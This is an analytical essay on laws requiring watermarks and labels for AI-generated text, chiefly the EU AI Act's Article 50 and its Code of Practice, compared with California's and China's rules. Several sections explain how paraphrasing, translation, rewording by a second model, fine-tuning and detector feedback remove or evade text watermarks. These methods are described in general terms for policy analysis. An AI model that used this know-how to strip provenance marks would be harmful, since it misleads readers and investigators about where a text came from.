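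Anthropic marks everything, including translations. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, contrasts this with the Act's lenient treatment of published articles. Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label, while an email that Claude has only corrected may contain a watermark.

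The article may also contain a watermark, because the editor's review doesn't exempt the chatbot's provider from its own duty. But readers won't see it, and most have no way to check for it.

The exemption for translation lets a company lawfully offer a translation service that adds no mark of its own and destroys most of any mark the text already had. In experiments by He and colleagues, translation removed nearly all of the watermark signal.

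The rule also excludes computer code and the comments in it, so providers do not have to mark the kind of output where a watermark is often weakest. OpenAI marks code anyway, according to *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026).

Article 50 places no duties on private individuals and does not ban removing marks. The European Commission gives a student who has AI write their homework as an example of exempt use. The student doesn't have to disclose this or preserve the watermark, although the school may have its own rules.

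Online platforms are exempt too if they only pass on other people's content. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks, but they do not breach Article 50 by stripping the metadata from an uploaded file.

### The Code of Practice and the 200-token rule

"Robust" and "reliable" are too vague for engineers to build to, so the Commission had independent experts draw up more detailed rules. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published these in June 2026 as the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way.

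Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged the Code adequate, so supervisors will mainly check whether a signatory has kept its commitments. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are good enough, and authorities in different countries may assess them separately. The Commission expects such a company to compare its measures with the Code's point by point. Even for signatories, following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

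For images, audio, video and text in files, the Code currently requires at least two layers of marking. Text that stands alone needs only one:

| Text | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| In a PDF or Word file, 200 tokens or more | required | required |
| Free-form, such as a chat answer, 200 tokens or more | not required | required |
| In a PDF or Word file, under 200 tokens | required | not required |
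| Free-form, under 200 tokens | not required | not required |

Bontcheva and colleagues explain the single layer by saying that free-form text can't carry metadata. C2PA can attach a record to such text with invisible characters, but people lose these records so easily that requiring them would add little protection.

Providers may also log their output and check text against the logs, but logging alone doesn't satisfy the Code. Providers that keep logs must let users control what is stored and for how long.

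The 200-token limit, about 150 English words, exempts many product reviews, most social media posts and a good share of emails. Someone who wants to flood a website with short fake reviews can use a compliant service and leave no watermark, unless the provider chooses to mark short texts as well. Pooling hundreds of these unmarked reviews wouldn't help an investigator, because none of them contains a watermark signal.

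Bontcheva and colleagues chose 200 tokens as the threshold because they think current methods have "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length. OpenAI's detection rate of about 80% for psychology passages is roughly consistent with this, but length is a poor guide to whether a watermark can be detected in predictable text. For a watermark based on Aaronson's rule, a text with a fifth as much entropy per token must be 25 times as long to reach the same score, or 5,000 tokens instead of 200. The Code requires a watermark in a 300-token mathematical derivation, even though the watermark will probably be undetectable. It doesn't require one in a 190-token story, where a detector might well find it.

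In languages whose words take several tokens each, the Code requires a watermark in much shorter passages, even though detection is harder there. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the minimum length to fall as methods improve.

Signatories also promise to preserve metadata on material that users upload, and to forbid users from removing it. They may not sell or advertise tools designed to defeat the marks. This bars signatories from offering a "humanizer", but companies that specialise in such tools have little reason to sign.

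### Required tests without pass marks

Before releasing a system, and regularly afterwards, a signatory has to test its marks and detectors. The reliability tests cover unedited text of different lengths and subjects, and must include text that doesn't carry the provider's mark. The robustness tests cover three groups of changes that matter for text:

1. **Ordinary edits:** replacing words, inserting or deleting characters, swapping letters for lookalikes, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back.
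2. **Changes of medium:** printing a text and scanning it in again, or changing the file format.
3. **Attacks:** removing a mark, copying it onto other content, regenerating the content, or altering marked content to misrepresent its origin.

This list covers most of the ways researchers have removed or forged text watermarks. However, the Code does not set a minimum detection rate, a maximum false-positive rate or the number of words a tester must replace. Its only number for the performance of text watermarks is the 200-token limit, which determines only which texts need a watermark.

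OpenAI's detection rate was 66% after it replaced 10% of the words and 17% after it replaced 25%. Both figures would count as results of a word-replacement test under the Code. A company that replaced only 2% of the words could report a higher rate, and a supervisor would have no rule requiring a harder test.

The glossary adds to the uncertainty by describing the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated, which covers only false alarms. Under a literal reading, a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. A supervisor could reject that reading because the reliability requirement also covers how accurately the detector finds marks. Still, a company that reports a "low error rate" may not have disclosed how many marked texts its detector misses.

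Bontcheva and colleagues left out numbers because these marks have no recognised benchmarks yet. Until the AI Office endorses some, companies use their own tests, and bringing in outside experts is optional. Authorities can ask for the documentation and for access to the marks and detectors. The Code doesn't require companies to publish their results, which may be why the public still has no error rates for the detectors that Google and Anthropic use.

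One argument for waiting to set a fixed detection rate is that it would have to specify the model, the language, the kind of text and the amount of editing. Another is that a number chosen too early could push companies to design watermarks for the test instead of for ordinary use. But without numbers, a regulator can hardly show that a weak watermark breaks the rules, and the company can also defend itself by citing the phrase "to the extent technically feasible".

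The clearest example is paraphrasing, which the Code lists among typical processing operations, alongside changes as small as inserting a character. The watermarks that researchers have tested on recent chat models mostly do not survive paraphrasing. For now, the requirement obliges companies to measure and document this failure, but not to prevent it.

### One question, many detectors

Someone who finds a suspicious text usually doesn't know which company's model wrote it, so checking it properly means asking every provider in turn.

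In a study completed for the Commission in January 2026, Puccetti compared watermarks, marks in a model's weights, metadata, provider logs and classifiers. He found that no single method meets all of the Act's requirements. Methods that survive editing can be forged, while signed metadata and other methods that resist forgery are easy to remove. Combining the two kinds doesn't fully solve this, because a forger can delete the metadata and change a few words, leaving only the watermark to detect.

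Puccetti also concludes that none of the five methods can meet the interoperability requirement unless providers agree with each other and with regulators. He proposes two ways to organise this:

- **A centralised verifier.** A trusted authority runs one public website, and providers join voluntarily. The website first looks for authentic metadata. If it finds none, it sends the text to each provider's detector and reports whether any of them recognises it.
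- **A decentralised verifier.** Several trusted third parties offer the same kind of service, which requires less standardisation from the providers.

The Code leaves the choice of method to the companies but sets a date. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions, or another that works comparably well:

- a standard way for outside software to send queries to the right detectors and read their answers;
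- a "signpost" in the content, which anyone can read and which identifies the detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join.

The first option could support either of Puccetti's verifiers. The third is close to his centralised verifier, except that companies, rather than a public authority, would run it.

Checking a text with many detectors produces more false alarms. If ten providers' detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a human-written text is nearly 10%. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, OpenAI's detector would probably find only about half of unedited 200-token passages. Neither the Code nor the guidelines specifies how to divide the permitted errors among the detectors.

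A signpost would avoid most of these extra checks, but it has to survive in the text along with the watermark. Anyone can read it, so anyone who wants to remove it knows where to look. Sending a text to every provider also gives a private document to several companies, so the Code requires them to delete submitted texts immediately after the check.

The European Commission would prefer detectors that run on the user's own device, because they would better protect privacy. This works for signed metadata, but detecting today's text watermarks requires the secret key, and a company that put the key on millions of phones could not keep it secret for long. Watermarks that anyone can check exist, but the signature that Fairoze and colleagues embedded took up 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, far more than the Code's limit of 200.

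Under the privacy rules in the Commission's guidelines, providers also should not process information about the person who created the content for the purpose of marking it. A watermark containing a user's account number would therefore be hard to defend, even if it helped investigators trace a fraud.

### Open-weight models

An open licence doesn't release a provider from Article 50. If a company publishes a complete chatbot as open-source software, the chatbot has to mark its text. The European Commission classes model weights alone as a component, not an AI system, so it only encourages their developers to build in a mark.

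The duty then falls on whoever turns the weights into a product. A start-up that downloads a model, adds a chat window and sells the result in the EU under its own name becomes a provider and must mark the output. It can do this without changing the weights.

Model developers can also sign the Code voluntarily. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage them to add model-level watermarks and supply a detector before release, so that smaller companies can rely on both. Other signatories must forbid users to remove metadata, but developers who publish under an open licence need only describe keeping it as good practice.

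These rules require little of someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer for private purposes. They do not require anyone to build a watermark into the weights, and if a developer adds one voluntarily, ordinary fine-tuning often removes much of it.

### Compliance by December 2026

*Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic as one of the first large developers to explain in practical terms how it would comply. Anthropic signed the Code as a provider of both models and finished systems, and it applies its watermark worldwide.

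OpenAI also cites its commitments under the Code, but it mostly limits its watermark to users in the EU and leaves API customers to switch it on themselves.

The API option moves part of the responsibility to OpenAI's customers. If a French company builds a writing app on OpenAI's model and leaves the watermark off, it is the app's provider and is responsible for the unmarked text. Anthropic likewise tells companies that build on Claude to work out for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products, although text from those products will normally carry Claude's watermark by default.

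OpenAI's regional limit may not satisfy the Act, which also covers providers outside the EU if people use their output there. The European Commission allows for incidental or unforeseeable use, but only for systems that are not on the EU market. ChatGPT is on that market, so an article it writes for an American website with many European readers might need a mark. OpenAI could reply that the system it offers to Europeans complies. No court has ruled on this.

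These marks are all new, and the deadline for older systems passed only days ago. It is too early to tell how strictly authorities will enforce the rule or whether they will accept watermarks that fail after moderate editing.

### Who can use the detectors

The Act is meant to help ordinary people tell where content comes from, but they can't yet check text for Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermark. Anthropic limits access to eligible organisations and some business customers. Organisations can apply to OpenAI for text checks, and the company decides case by case. Those it has approved include AI research and academic institutions, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*. Anyone can use OpenAI's checker for images, audio files and PDFs.

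The Code normally requires signatories to offer their detectors to the public for free, but it lets them restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts because that detector's results are less reliable and could mislead people. Signatories must still give access to authorities, media, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups with a legitimate need. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors become standard.

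Unreliable results are a good reason for caution, because a teacher could take a negative result as proof that a student wrote the text, or a positive one as proof of cheating. An organisation with trained staff is less likely to make these mistakes, but a school may not have such staff.

Restricting access to detectors also makes forgery and removal harder, because attackers with access can use a detector's results to guide their edits. This risk would remain even if detection became highly reliable, although the Code's reason for restricting access could then no longer apply.

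In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) argues against the restriction. She calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" because a provider can comply fully while the person looking at the content learns nothing. Article 50(5) does require providers to give people the information clearly, no later than their first exposure to the content. But the European Commission interprets "first exposure" to a hidden mark as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens a detector. Most readers of AI-generated text have no detector, so they can't reach that moment.

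The restriction is hardest to defend when a university accuses a student, who can't repeat the test or try it on essays they wrote unaided. Under the Code, anyone with access to the detector can ask for a digitally signed copy of a result, with a time stamp and a hash that identifies the exact text tested. A student could insist that the university produce this record, which would prove which version it had checked but wouldn't show how often the detector makes mistakes.

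A fairer arrangement within the present rules would let an independent body run tests for accused people. The body would handle too few queries to be much use to a forger.

### California leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio. Each generated file must contain a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The provider must also offer a free public tool that detects this disclosure. Under a later amendment, these duties began on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

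The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as this is technically feasible. This is stricter than the EU's "robust" and would be very hard to satisfy for text. Since one paraphrase can remove a text watermark, providers would have to rely entirely on the feasibility exception if the requirement were read strictly.

Leaving out text avoids this problem and the dispute over who may use a text detector. It also means that the law doesn't cover machine-written essays, reviews or news articles. If a chatbot produces a report with an illustration, the law requires a disclosure in the illustration but not in the surrounding text. Californians may still receive watermarked text from Claude, because Anthropic applies its European policy worldwide.

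### China requires labels that people can see

China took almost the opposite approach. Its measures for labelling AI-generated content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require two kinds of label:

- **An explicit label** that readers can notice. For text, the provider can put a notice or symbol at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. It can also show a notice in the chat window, next to the text.
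- **An implicit label** in the metadata of a generated file, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

A visible label has a large advantage over a watermark because readers can understand it without a key or a detector. It also works as well on a ten-word message as on a novel. But it is much easier to remove, since anyone can delete a line of text without leaving a trace. A notice beside the text in a chat window is lost when someone copies only the answer.

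China tries to make up for this with duties on people and platforms. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels or supply tools for doing so. Platforms have to check the metadata of uploaded files and add a label of their own:

| What the platform finds | Label it adds |
|---|---|
| metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | AI-generated |
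| no such metadata, but the user declares AI use | possibly AI-generated |
| neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | suspected AI-generated |

The three levels reflect the fact that a missing record is weak evidence. The EU's rules leave the wording of each detector's result to convey this. But a paragraph pasted into a post has no file metadata, so the platform depends on the user's honesty or on its own classifier. A classifier can apply the "suspected" label to people whose own writing resembles a machine's.

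Users can also obtain text without the visible label if they ask. The provider must first make them accept responsibility for labelling it, and must keep records of the request for at least six months. These records make some later misuse traceable, but they also reduce users' privacy, which the EU's guidelines are meant to protect.

### Which editors each law can reach

The table compares the laws' likely effects on four kinds of editor, assuming that providers comply. The EU entries refer to texts of at least 200 tokens.

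| Editor | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, who pastes the text unchanged | a detector will often find the watermark | no effect on text | readers see the label if it was in the copied text |
| Light editor, who changes some words by hand | detection is likely only in longer texts | no effect on text | the editor can delete the label, but the law forbids doing so maliciously |
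| Paraphraser, who has another model reword the text | the first watermark is mostly lost, but the second provider must add its own | no effect on text | the second provider must add a new label |
| Expert, who works until the mark is gone | little effect | no effect on text | the ban applies, if someone can prove a breach |

The EU's rule affects paraphrasing with a model more than the test results suggest, because text that a model has substantially rewritten also requires a mark. If a student asks Gemini to reword an answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's detector will probably find nothing, but a service that checked the text with both companies' detectors could still identify it as machine-written. The February 2027 interoperability deadline may therefore matter more for paraphrased text than making watermarks more robust.

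This protection fails if the second model's output is not marked. The student could use an open-weight model at home that adds no mark, a provider that ignores the law, or a translation service that the Act exempts. China's rules have a similar gap for models that people run themselves, although its ban on malicious removal covers the person who removes a label as well as the tool. To enforce that ban, an authority must first discover that the text once had a label.
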